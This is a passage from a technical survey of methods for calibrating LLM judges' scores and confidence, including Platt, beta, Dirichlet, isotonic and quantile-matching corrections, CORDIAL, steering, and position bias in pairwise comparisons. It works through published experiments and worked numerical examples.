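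Studies of models' confidence in their own answers show both sides of this trade-off. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that temperature scaling could raise ECE by up to 0.18 and the Brier score by up to 0.06, and recommends Platt scaling instead. *Pinocchio* (2026) trained a predictor of whether a model's answer is correct and applied it to domains left out of the training. About 100 labels from the new domain reduced ECE from 0.271 to 0.050 with Platt scaling and to 0.080 with isotonic regression, but neither method restored the AUROC lost in the change of domain. On mathematical questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found large improvements with as few as 50 labels.

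Calibration maps sometimes transfer without new labels. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted Platt scaling on each of three datasets, and every map improved calibration on the other two. Transfer requires the model to be miscalibrated in the same direction in both domains. A map that lowers confidence will help in another domain where the model is also overconfident, but will worsen calibration where it is underconfident.

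### What an accuracy gap can show

A developer can't always spot a bad transfer by comparing the share of correct answers in the two domains. Afrin and Shihab show this with a simple example in which half of the answers in every domain get a score of 0.25 and half get 0.75.

| Stated probability | Correct in the source | Correct in new domain A | Correct in new domain B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 75% |
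| 0.75 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| All answers | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The scores are calibrated in the source, so the fitted map leaves them unchanged. The accuracy gap is zero for both new domains. In A the calibration error is 0, while in B every stated probability is wrong by 0.5, so the calibration error is 1/2. (Calibration error here means ECE without bins.)

A large accuracy gap can still reveal a problem, because the calibration error is at least the absolute difference between the share of correct answers and the average corrected probability. Suppose 80% of answers are correct in the source, and the map's corrected probabilities average 0.8 there. If only 50% are correct in the new domain and the average drops only to 0.7, the calibration error there is at least 0.2, which is the accuracy gap of 0.3 minus the 0.1 drop in the average probability.

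In the experiment, the gap only weakly predicted the change in Brier score from source-fitted Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and 0.09 with the second set of answers. Computing the gap from the same labels as the outcome would have inflated the correlation to 0.44. The judge's raw Brier score on the 16 new labels predicted the corrected Brier score more reliably with both sets of answers, but a developer who has those labels can use them to fit a map instead.

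### Correcting without labels from the new domain

Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee a good correction from unlabelled answers alone. They consider a new domain in which every case looks the same and gets the same raw score. In one version, 25% of the answers are correct, and in the other 75% are. However many answers there are, the unlabelled data are the same in both versions, so any method returns the same probability q for both. Its errors are |q − 0.25| and |q − 0.75|, which add up to at least 0.5, so one of them is at least 0.25.

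A correction without new labels therefore needs an assumption. *Importance weighting* assumes that the same input has the same chance of a correct answer in both domains, and that only the mix of inputs differs. Suppose 80% of the source questions are short and 20% are long, and the new domain has the opposite mix. One then gives each short question a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each long one a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 when fitting the map. In general, the weight is

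w(x) = P_new(x) / P_source(x),

and the weighted average loss in the source equals the average loss in the new domain. This works only if every kind of input in the new domain also occurs in the source.

The weights usually have to be estimated. Afrin and Shihab trained a classifier to distinguish source questions from new-domain questions by their words. A source question's weight is proportional to c / (1 − c), where c is the classifier's probability that the question comes from the new domain. But a programming task shares so few words with an arithmetic problem that the classifier separated most pairs of domains perfectly. No source question resembled the new domain much more than the others, so the weights were almost equal. Weighted and ordinary Platt scaling both had a Brier score of 0.362.

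An artificial test shows that the code worked. The researchers used real judgments to build source and new domains with the same range of scores in very different proportions. In this test, weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, close to the 0.257 obtained with the exact weights. The natural domains had too little overlap for weighting to help, at least when overlap was measured by words. A method that compares questions by difficulty or length might find more overlap.

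Another correction assumes that only the share of correct answers changes between domains. It also helped in an artificial test built to satisfy its assumption, lowering the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. On natural domains, it raised the Brier score by an average of 0.023 compared with the raw scores, and made it worse in 49% of transfers.

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, use a different assumption to correct models' confidence in their own answers. They train a probe on labelled source questions to predict correctness from richer information than the confidence score. The probe then predicts correctness for unlabelled questions in the new domain, and isotonic regression fits a map from raw confidence to those predictions. The map is accurate if the probe's errors average out to zero among answers with the same raw confidence. If the probe's predictions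 are always 0.08 too high, the map's will be too, however many unlabelled questions there are.

Across six shifts in difficulty, task or subject, this method lowered squared error by 5% to 16% compared with isotonic regression fitted to the source labels. It used 500 labelled source questions and 500 unlabelled new ones. It was less reliable elsewhere, and on harder mathematics problems it helped a Llama model but not a Qwen model. Without labels from the new domain, users cannot know in advance whether it will help.

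### Why rejecting a bad map takes so many labels

Afrin and Shihab also turned their lower bound into a test that can reject a transferred map. It estimates the accuracy gap and the average probabilities from labelled samples, then subtracts an allowance for sampling error. With n labels in a domain, the allowance for each average is

ε = √(ln(4(K + 1)/δ) / (2n)),

where K is the number of maps under test and δ is the accepted chance of a mistake. The test subtracts 4ε for the source and 2ε for the new domain.

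With six maps, δ = 0.05 and 16 labels in each domain, ε is 0.44 and the total allowance is 2.67. An accuracy gap can't exceed 1, so the test can't reject any map. With 1,024 labels in each domain, the allowance is 0.33, so the test can prove that a map's calibration error exceeds 0.1 only if the estimated bound exceeds 0.43 before the allowance is subtracted. In simulations, the test made no false rejections but rejected only 13% of the maps with errors above 0.1, so failing to reject a map is no evidence that it is good.

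Testing whether a correction improves on the raw scores can take fewer labels. Dey and colleagues use a stake that starts at 1. Each labelled question multiplies the stake by a factor above 1 if the corrected score had the smaller squared error, and below 1 if the raw score did. They adopt the correction only if the stake ends at 20 or more. If the correction is no better on average, the expected stake never grows, so the chance of adopting it is at most 5%. In 47,400 replays on stored data, this rule adopted a better candidate correction 43% of the time, compared with 15% for a standard confidence bound. Most of the adopted candidates used more information than the raw score.

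### Better probabilities, worse decisions

A lower Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions at a fixed threshold. Suppose a judge gives each answer in a group a probability of 1.0, but only 70% of them are correct. A calibration map lowers the probability to 0.48. The squared difference between the probability and the actual accuracy falls from 0.09 to 0.048, which lowers the Brier score by the same amount. But a rule that accepts answers at 0.5 or above now abstains on all of them. If the loss is 1 for a wrong acceptance and 0.5 for an abstention, the average loss rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

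Afrin and Shihab observed this kind of loss with that threshold and abstention cost. Platt scaling fitted on the seven other domains raised the average cost from 0.507 to 0.728 and cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%. The extra abstentions account for 0.185 of the 0.221 increase. Afrin and Shihab don't state the cost of a wrong acceptance, but their figures imply that it was above 1, because otherwise the average cost after correction could not have exceeded 0.685.

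A small change in confidence can greatly change how many answers a fixed threshold accepts. In an experiment by Dey and colleagues, the rule accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. Adapting the calibration map to harder mathematics problems lowered a Qwen model's highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero.

If the correction is a strictly increasing map, applying it to the threshold as well as the scores gives the same decisions as before. But a threshold based on costs should stay fixed, and the probabilities near it have to be accurate. For example, the threshold is 0.9 when a review costs a tenth as much as a wrong acceptance.

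### Calibrating a panel of judges

One can also combine several judges before correcting the result. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) does this on four benchmarks of answer pairs with known winners, using panels of 38 to 174 judges. A judge with accuracy a adds ln(a / (1 − a)) to the log-odds of the answer it picks. If ten judges with 70% accuracy agree, the odds are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. This assumes that the judges make independent mistakes, but they often make the same ones, so the combined probabilities are far too extreme. On JudgeBench, the combined probabilities had a log loss of 1.22, worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 0.5, although the panel was right 74% of the time.

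Li corrects them with *beta calibration*, which has three parameters:

g(p) = σ(a · ln p + b · ln(1 − p) + c).

Beta calibration is equivalent to Platt scaling when b = −a. Separate values for a and b let it correct probabilities near 1 and near 0 by different amounts. That flexibility did not help with 24 source labels in Afrin and Shihab's study, where beta calibration lowered the Brier score by 0.046, slightly less than Platt scaling did.

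After beta calibration, Li's full panel had a log loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.019 for the five most accurate judges. On RewardBench 2, the losses were 0.006 and 0.013. Before calibration, the five most accurate judges had done better. Li concludes that developers with labelled data should usually keep weak judges. This makes sense in theory, because if developers knew exactly how the votes relate to the truth, adding a judge could never raise the expected loss. A judge right 30% of the time would then be as useful as one right 70% of the time, because they could reverse its verdicts.

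The measured losses, however, are implausibly low. In one analysis on JudgeBench, beta calibration raised accuracy from 74% to 99.9%. A map that keeps the order of the scores, as this one largely did, can reach that accuracy only if a single cut-off on the original scores classifies almost all the pairs correctly. Either the panel already ranked the pairs almost perfectly, which is implausible for these judges, or nearly all the labels were the same.

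The second explanation also fits another result. Isotonic regression and an unrestricted form of beta calibration both had a log loss of 0.001 on every benchmark, which matches −ln 0.999, the loss from giving the highest permitted probability to an outcome that always happens. Li attributes this to overfitting, but overfitting should raise the loss on the held-out pairs used for evaluation. Most likely, the data listed the correct answer in the same position almost every time, and the calibration maps reproduced that base rate. Swapping the two answers and their label in a random half of the pairs would test this, since a map that had learned only the base rate would then have a log loss of about 0.69. Until someone runs that check, the comparison between full and selected panels is weak evidence about which judges to keep.

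### Collapse toward the base rate

Returning almost the same probability for every case isn't always an error. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had eight models rate texts from 0 to 100 for qualities such as politeness and formality. A rating counted as correct if it was within a set distance, such as 10 points, of the human rating, and the models stated how likely that was. The researchers then fitted maps with 1,000 labelled examples per dataset. For GPT-5-mini, the averages over nine datasets were as follows:

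| Map | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.485 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.256 | 0.249 |
| Platt scaling | 0.031 | 0.157 |
| Beta calibration | 0.023 | 0.160 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.026 | 0.162 |

Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression pushed the outputs into a narrow range around the base rate. Wang and colleagues call this "resolution collapse" and prefer temperature scaling because it keeps the order of the outputs, although Platt scaling with a positive slope does too. Their Brier scores favour the other three methods, at about 0.157 against 0.249 for temperature scaling. A constant prediction of 0.5 would also score about 0.249, so temperature scaling flattened the confidence too, but toward 0.5 instead of the base rate. A constant prediction of 0.2 would score about 0.157 if a fifth of the ratings were correct.

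The collapse shows that the raw confidence contained little information. Dey and colleagues split the expected Brier score into three parts: randomness in the outcome, useful information that the score doesn't contain, and error in the score's scale. A calibration map can only reduce the third part. In their example, a model states 0.9 for every answer, but 80% are correct, and all the wrong answers confuse minutes with hours. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16 and makes the model perfectly calibrated. The remaining 0.16 would vanish if the correction could use the type of question.

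Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier on GPT-5-nano's ratings and confidence, without human labels. This lowered the average Brier score from 0.376 to 0.248, again about what a constant prediction of 0.5 would score. Platt scaling of GPT-5-nano's own confidence reached 0.161 but needed human labels.

Adding information from inside the model has worked better. On yes-or-no questions, Dey and colleagues predicted correctness from both the answer probabilities and the hidden states of four models. Using these predictions directly gave Brier scores 0.012 to 0.017 lower than first reducing them to an increasing function of the raw confidence.

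## Correction experiments with ordinal scores

A correction for ordinal scores can either replace the judge's score with one closer to the human rating or predict how likely each human rating is. In the earlier example, when the judge gives a `4`, the human rating is 5 in 50% of cases, 4 in 30% and 3 in 20%. The best replacement depends on the goal. A 5 is most often exactly right, the mean of 4.3 has the smallest squared error, and any value from 4 to 5 has the smallest absolute error. The full distribution also gives the chance of a human rating of at least 4, but estimating it usually takes more labels.

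### Quantile matching

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen compared 17 ways of replacing scores in *Quantiles, Not Points*. The one they favor is *quantile matching*, an old method for putting the results of two exams on a common scale. It replaces each judge score with the human rating at the same position in the distribution. If 30% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower, a 3 becomes the rating that lies 30% of the way up the human ratings. In symbols,

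g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)),

where F_J(j) is the share of judge scores at or below j, and F_H⁻¹(u) is the lowest rating that has at least a share u of the human ratings at or below it.

Suppose a judge and a human grader each rate the same 100 answers, and the judge is harsher.

| Rating | Judge's scores | Share at or below | Human ratings | Share at or below | Judge's score becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
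| 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.70 | 30 | 0.40 | 5 |
| 5 | 30 | 1.00 | 60 | 1.00 | 5 |

After the correction, there are 10 threes, 20 fours and 70 fives, close to the human counts of 10, 30 and 60. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the average number of points by which ratings would have to move to turn one into the other. On a scale with steps of one, it equals the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares. The distance from the human ratings is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.60 for the raw scores and 0.10 for the corrected ones.

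With continuous scores, the distance would be zero. F_J(J) is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the chance that g(J) is at most t is exactly F_H(t). On a five-point scale, an exact match is usually impossible, because the 40 answers with a raw score of 4 must all get the same corrected score.

The treatment of ties also matters when scores are coarse. If a judge gives every answer a 4, then F_J(4) = 1 and the formula turns every score into the highest human rating. *A likelihood analysis of quantile-matching transformations* (2020) instead counts only half of the tied scores. Under that rule, the same judge's 4s would become the median human rating, which is a more sensible guess.

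### Seventeen corrections on five datasets

Subasic and colleagues used five datasets in which people had rated summaries, chatbot answers or longer conversations from 1 to 5. The four main judges, GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B, made about 62,600 judgments in total on these datasets. The researchers fitted a separate map for each combination of judge and human-rated quality, such as coherence, and tested it on a held-out 30% of the data. The table gives medians across these combinations for some of the methods. The raw values were calculated from the published percentage improvements.

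| Method | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Quantile matching of the judge's full distribution | 0.53 | 0.24 | 55% |
| Few-shot exemplars | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Platt scaling | 0.62 | 0.41 | 55% |

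Quantile matching lowered the median error by 31% and ranked first in 7 of the 15 combinations of dataset and measure, more than any other method. Its advantage is in the distribution of the corrected scores. The few-shot exemplars method was slightly more accurate for individual answers. It finds the labelled answers with the nearest judge scores and averages their human ratings, and despite its name, it doesn't put examples in the judge's prompt.

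Isotonic regression and Platt scaling made that distribution worse. This is a normal effect of regression, which predicts an average and so gives less varied ratings than people do. If the correlation between judge and human ratings is 0.5, the predictions of a linear regression have half the standard deviation of the human ratings. A developer who uses such predictions to count the answers people would rate 1 or 5 will get too low a count, even if each prediction is the best available guess.

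The comparison probably overstates the performance of quantile matching and the other methods that update after each label. The researchers tested these methods repeatedly on the held-out answers as labels came in, and the plots behind the results use each method's best checkpoint. They tested isotonic regression and Platt scaling only once each. Another summary in the study partly avoids this problem by averaging over the updates. In that summary, quantile matching has an error of 0.61, against 0.63 for the best method fitted once on all labels.

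More labels helped little. For the methods fitted once, going from 10% of the available labels to all of them lowered the error by 4.3%. Stopping a run after 200 labels typically left its error 5% to 6% above its own best result. The dataset mattered more. On BiGGen Bench, which has a separate rubric for each question, every method had a higher error than was typical on the other four datasets. A `3` there can mean different things on different questions, so a single map has to average over different relationships between judge and human ratings.

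### A perfect match with no information

Quantile matching uses only the counts of each judge score and each human rating, not how the scores and ratings pair up on individual answers. In the example with 100 answers, it would produce the same map whether the judge ranked the answers exactly as the human grader did or gave scores unrelated to the human ratings.

| | Judge ranks answers as people do | Judge's scores are unrelated |
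|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, raw | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Mean absolute error, corrected | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Wasserstein distance, corrected | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The Wasserstein distance is equally good in both cases. If the scores are unrelated to the human ratings, an answer with a corrected score of 3 is just as likely to have a human rating of 5 as any other answer. The correction still lowers the absolute error by 35%, because it makes the judge less harsh overall. Giving every answer a 5 would lower the error further, to 0.50.

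This is the difference between *marginal* and *conditional* agreement. Scores agree marginally if their overall distribution matches the human one. They agree conditionally if, among the answers that received the same predicted distribution, human ratings follow that distribution. *Distribution Calibration for Regression* (2019) draws the same distinction for numerical forecasts, and points out that a marginal guarantee holds only on average over all predictions. Marginal agreement is enough if the correction is used to estimate how many answers people would rate 5, but deciding which answers to publish requires conditional agreement.

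Weather forecasters have encountered this problem with this method, which they call quantile mapping. *How suitable is quantile mapping for postprocessing GCM precipitation forecasts?* (2017) tested it on rainfall forecasts from climate models. Even when forecasts and rainfall were positively correlated, the method couldn't ensure that the corrected forecasts were at least as skillful as the historical climate record, which is the study's definition of coherence.

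A short calculation shows how strong the correlation has to be. Suppose the corrected scores have the same mean and the same variance σ² as the human ratings, and their correlation with those ratings is r. The expected squared error is then

σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r).

Always predicting the mean human rating gives a squared error of σ². Matched scores therefore beat this constant only if r is above 0.5. Linear regression has an error of σ²(1 − r²), which is never higher than the constant's. At r = 0.5, matched scores have an error of σ² and regression has an error of 0.75σ².

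The median rank correlation in the comparison by Subasic and colleagues stayed at 0.494 after correction, so a typical judge in their data was near the point where matching the distribution stops beating a constant prediction. This is approximate, because the formula uses r and squared error, while the researchers reported rank correlation and absolute error. None of the 17 methods predicted a constant, so we can't tell from the published results how much of the 31% improvement depended on the judge's scores for individual answers.

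The same doubt applies to their finding that correction lets cheap judges compete with expensive ones. Averaged over the methods, correction shrank the difference in error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5 by 84%, to 0.023. But a correction that ignored the judge's score and always returned the median human rating would eliminate this difference. Showing that the cheaper judge is good enough would also require comparing how well the two judges' scores distinguish between answers.

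### The mean of the judge's own distribution

When a judge returns only a score, some information about the answer is lost before any correction starts. A judge that returns `5` may have given 5 nearly all of the probability, or only slightly more than it gave 4. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the mode, which is the most probable rating, with the mean of all ratings weighted by their token probabilities. In their illustration, two stories tie with a mode of 5, but the first has a higher mean (3.84 versus 3.31).

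The experiments tested GPT-4o and three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench and MT-Bench. Using the mean identified the human-preferred answer more often than using the mode in 92 of 120 cases. In 40 of these cases, each answer was rated separately from 1 to 9, and the mean did better in more than 30 of them. The other 80 cases used pairwise formats.

The gains came almost entirely from ties. When Llama 3.1 8B rated answers without writing out its reasoning, the two answers had the same modal score in 35% of RewardBench pairs. Comparing mean scores identified the better answer in 69% of those pairs, which raised accuracy over all pairs from 72.2% to 79.3%. Where the modes differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

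Using the mean rating instead of the mode helped less when the judge wrote out its reasoning before rating. Reasoning cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings on RewardBench from about 10% of the scale's length to 4%, so the mean was usually close to the mode. With reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B reached only 72.7% using the mean, compared with 69.6% using the mode.

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tested how well the mean and mode of a judge's score distribution predict human ratings, which is a different task from picking the better of two answers. They used 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with several human ratings per answer, and measured the distance between judge and human ratings as a fraction of the scale's length. For GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness, the mean was slightly further from the human ratings than the mode (0.221 against 0.218), while for Llama it was slightly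 closer (0.255 against 0.259). The mean separates answers that share a mode, but if the judge is a point too harsh, its mean is also about a point too low.

Using the judge's whole distribution instead of one number lowered the distance to 0.188 for GPT-4o and 0.219 for Llama, without requiring human labels. On MT-Bench, where the human judgments were preferences between answers, the full distribution was only slightly better than the mode or the mean, and sometimes worse.

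### Five parameters for an ordinal judge

CORDIAL, Wang and colleagues' method, uses five parameters to correct the judge's full score distribution so that it predicts the human one. It can correct for a judge whose scores are consistently one step off, which simple mixing with the overall frequencies cannot do.

| Parameter | What it adjusts |
|---|---|
| Temperature τ | How extreme the judge's probabilities are |
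| Offset d | A constant shift up or down the scale |
| Gain s | Ratings that are too close together or too far apart |
| Concentration κ | How widely human ratings spread around the shifted rating |
| Strength ρ | How far to trust the judge rather than the overall frequencies |

Let q(y) be the judge's probability for rating y after the temperature has been applied. CORDIAL moves each rating y to the point c = s·y + d and spreads its probability around that point in a bell shape:

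G(z | c) = exp(−κ(z − c)²) / Σ_v exp(−κ(v − c)²).

It then mixes the result with π, the overall frequencies of the human ratings:

p̂(z) = ρ Σ_y q(y) G(z | s·y + d) + (1 − ρ) π(z).

Suppose a judge assigns probability 1 to a score of 4, and the fitted values are d = 0.8, s = 1, κ = 1 and ρ = 0.9. The center is then 4.8, and G gives probabilities of 0.629 to a 5, 0.345 to a 4 and 0.026 to a 3. If 30% of all human ratings are 5s, the corrected probability of a 5 is 0.9 × 0.629 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.596. Mixing the judge's original distribution with the human rating frequencies, without G, would give a 5 a probability of at most 0.3, because the judge assigned it 0.

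Wang and colleagues also prove that this correction never reverses the order of two judgments. One distribution is higher than another if, for every rating, it gives at least as much probability to that rating or better. If the judge's distribution for answer A is higher than its distribution for answer B, the same is true after correction. The key step is that for two centers c₁ < c₂, the ratio G(z | c₂) / G(z | c₁) is proportional to exp(2κ(c₂ − c₁)z), which grows with z, so raising the center moves probability toward higher ratings. The gain s is positive, so a higher raw rating has a higher center, and mixing both results with the same frequencies preserves their order.

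With a handful of labels, many settings of the five parameters fit about equally well, so CORDIAL averages the predictions of 300 plausible settings, giving more weight to those that fit better. It starts from a prior belief that the judge is roughly right (no offset, a gain of 1 and a strength of 0.95) and updates this with the labels before averaging. With ten labels or fewer, averaging lowered the log loss by up to 0.134 compared with using the single best setting, but from 100 labels on it made no difference.

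The full method combines several versions of this correction with temperature scaling and two other standard calibrators, and weights each one by how well it predicts labels left out of its fit. The order guarantee doesn't cover those additions. In tests with 20 labels, CORDIAL clearly reversed the order of some neighbouring ratings in up to 10% of fits. Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible method, did so in 45% to 70%.

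### When flexibility starts to pay

*Dirichlet calibration* predicts

p̂(k) ∝ exp(b_k + Σ_j W_kj · ln q(j)),

where the sum runs over all the ratings j and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Every judge probability can influence every predicted rating, so the method can express almost any shift or change of shape. With only two outcomes, it reduces to beta calibration. On a five-point scale, it has 25 weights and 5 intercepts to estimate, and nothing in the formula tells it that a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1.

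Wang and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of Amazon reviews, where a model predicted the reviewer's star rating from the text, and on CMU-MOSEI, a set of video transcripts with sentiment ratings on seven levels. The table gives log losses for Qwen2.5-7B with 20 and 200 labels.

| Texts | Raw | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration | CORDIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music reviews | 1.34 | 0.69 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.45 | 0.47 / 0.42 |
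| Beauty reviews | 2.05 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 1.18 / 0.54 | 0.60 / 0.54 |
| Software reviews | 2.09 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 1.31 / 0.66 | 0.72 / 0.66 |
| Video transcripts | 5.81 | 1.68 / 1.66 | 2.02 / 1.22 | 1.33 / 1.17 |

Giving all ratings equal probability gives a log loss of ln 5 = 1.609 on the reviews and ln 7 = 1.946 on the transcripts. Three of the four raw results are worse than this baseline, and so is Dirichlet calibration with 20 labels on the transcripts. Temperature scaling fixes much of the overconfidence but improves little with more labels, because its single parameter can't correct a shift in the ratings.

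CORDIAL had the lowest log loss in 76 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and label budget (four models, four datasets and five budgets from 5 to 100 labels). Putting the same labels into the prompt as examples gave roughly similar accuracy with 20 to 100 labels, but a log loss 2.3 to 3.3 times as high as CORDIAL's.

Dirichlet calibration took a clear lead at 500 labels on two of the review sets, at 1,000 on the third and at 2,000 on the transcripts. A simple formula predicts the scale of these numbers. Estimating a parameter from n labels adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss. If the flexible method's best possible fit is better by δ, it should start to win at about

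n* = (difference in the number of parameters) / (2δ).

On the music reviews, Dirichlet calibration has 25 more parameters than CORDIAL and its advantage with many labels was 0.018, so it should overtake CORDIAL at about 700 labels (25 / 0.036). It did so at 1,000. At 2,000 labels, its lead was at most 0.042 on any of the four datasets, so a developer who picks CORDIAL and later collects more labels loses little.

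These experiments use reviews rather than model answers. Each review's label is the number of stars the reviewer chose, which is often fairly obvious from the text. Human graders who apply a rubric to chatbot answers disagree more, and their ratings may depend on things the LLM judge doesn't detect. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) presents another LLM rating method with the same basic aim. It uses a statistical model to link the LLM's ratings to the probability of each human rating. The model can include features suspected of making LLM and human judgments differ, but predictions improved even without them.

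Some reviewers consistently give higher scores than others who write similar reviews. Estimating a separate offset for each reviewer lowered the log loss by 0.044 to 0.100 once 11 or more of that person's earlier reviews were available. Where the same few people grade many answers, an offset for each grader could similarly predict part of what looks like noise in the labels.

### When human graders disagree

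On HelpSteer2, Wang, Zhang and Choi found only a weak link between GPT-4o's uncertainty as a judge and disagreement among human graders. The rank correlation between the spread of GPT-4o's ratings and that of the human ratings was 0.24 for helpfulness, 0.36 for correctness, and about zero for complexity and verbosity.

In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) tested corrections on 14 sets of labels, most with at least three ratings per item. Ten of the sets are ratings of summaries, dialogue responses and chatbot answers. The others are code preferences and three tasks with unordered categories. The judge was again Qwen2.5-7B. They measured results by *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions with no overlap.

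| Correction | Ten sets of ratings | All 14 sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.587 | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.496 | 0.476 |
| Conversion table | 0.389 | 0.393 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.379 | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.353 | 0.352 |

Among corrections that use only the judge's output, Dirichlet calibration did best. The conversion table came close, although it uses only the judge's most probable rating and returns the average human distribution for answers with that rating. The probabilities of the other ratings therefore added little for this judge. Results for three other judges were similar.

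Even a perfect prediction would not have a distance of zero, because three ratings only roughly reflect what people think. Suppose every grader is equally likely to give an answer a 4 or a 5. Three graders will all agree a quarter of the time and otherwise split two to one. The correct prediction of 50% for each rating then has an average distance of 0.21 from the observed ratings. A good part of the remaining 0.38 may be noise in the human ratings that no correction could remove.

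Some of the improvement also comes from matching the overall frequencies of the scores rather than from better predicting the scores of individual summaries. About 85% of the expert ratings for the consistency and fluency of summaries are 5s. Dirichlet calibration cut the distance from 0.772 to 0.209 for consistency and from 0.786 to 0.288 for fluency. Predicting the overall frequencies for every summary might have done nearly as well, but the main comparison doesn't include that baseline.

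Temperature scaling did poorly here even though Lyu and colleagues fitted it to the human distributions. It is more often fitted to majority labels, and *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) found that its error then grew steadily with disagreement among annotators. The paper recommends fitting to all the annotators' labels instead. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports an experiment on subjective text classification in which temperature scaling lowered one model's ECE from 0.193 to 0.079 but raised its distance to the annotators' distribution from 0.490 to 0.528. Both measures improved for some simpler models.

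Human-Residual Steering improved the ratings further by correcting the judge's hidden state rather than its output. It leaves the judge's weights unchanged and adds a small, learned correction at one layer. The size and direction of the correction depend on the answer, and the rest of the network then computes the ratings as usual. Because the correction uses information that the raw ratings don't contain, it can also reorder the answers. On the 11 sets with ordered labels, the average rank correlation with the mean human rating rose from 0.449 to 0.579.

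Steering's advantage over Dirichlet calibration in predicting the distribution is less clear. When Lyu and colleagues used a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Dirichlet calibration did better on 8 of the 14 sets. Steering also requires access to the model's internals. It transferred poorly between datasets in early tests and had mixed results when few labels were available.

Fine-tuning the judge gave the closest match, an average distance of 0.338 over the 14 sets. Lyu and colleagues adapted the method of *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), which trains the judge to reproduce the distribution of human ratings and perturbs that distribution during training to make the result more robust. This required training 10.1 million parameters, about 88 times as many as steering did. A fine-tuned model also did much better than the best corrected LLM in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels,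 Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), a study of emotion labels. The best of the three corrections in that study was isotonic regression, fitted separately for each emotion.

It is still uncertain how much a correction gains from using the order of the ratings. Dirichlet calibration, which ignores the order, was the best output correction on both the ratings and the unordered categories. Lyu and colleagues did not test CORDIAL or quantile matching, so we can't tell from their results whether an ordinal method would have done better. They trained their own method both with the ranked probability score, which takes order into account, and with log loss, which doesn't. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ranked probability score reduced the average Jensen–Shannon distance on the ordered sets from 0.389 to 0.370, but the improvement was only 0.002 when measured against individual human ratings.

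## Correction experiments with pairwise preferences

When an LLM judge compares two answers, its stated probability can depend on which answer comes first. Its verdicts on several pairs may not fit any ranking, and the human annotators who provide the labels may disagree or declare a tie. Many corrections for pairwise judges therefore start from a model of how comparisons work rather than a general-purpose calibration map.

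### Estimating the effect of order

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, estimate position bias and preferences at the same time. They compare whole chatbots, not single answers, and each judge has its own score s for every chatbot. For judge k, the log-odds of preferring chatbot i to chatbot j are

s_i − s_j + a · b_k,

where a is 1 if i's answer comes first and −1 if it comes second. This is the Bradley–Terry model with an added term for order. A positive b_k means that the judge favours whichever answer comes first.

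If the judge compares a pair in both orders, half the difference between the two log-odds is the order effect, and their mean is the preference. In the earlier example of position bias, the probabilities of 0.856 and 0.728 give an order effect of 0.4 and a preference share of 0.8.

Cai and colleagues prove that one can sometimes estimate the order effect even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose A comes before B, B before C, and C before A. Adding up the log-odds that the first chatbot wins cancels all the scores and leaves 3b_k, three times the order effect. But this works only if the Bradley–Terry model is right. A judge with no position bias that really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would produce the same data, and anyone fitting the model would mistake the cycle for position bias. Running every pair in both orders avoids this mistake.

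A simpler remedy is to average the probabilities from the two orders. Badshah and colleagues base an uncertainty measure called bidirectional preference entropy on this average, but averaging doesn't fully recover the scores. Suppose the bias b_k is 2, A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, so A leads C by 2. The averaged probabilities are 0.61 for A over B, 0.61 for B over C and 0.74 for A over C, with log-odds of 0.45, 0.45 and 1.05. In a Bradley–Terry model, the third value would have to be 0.90, the sum of the other two. With a milder bias of 0.4, the log-odds are 0.96, 0.96 and 1.94, which almost add up, so this error matters mainly for strongly biased judges.

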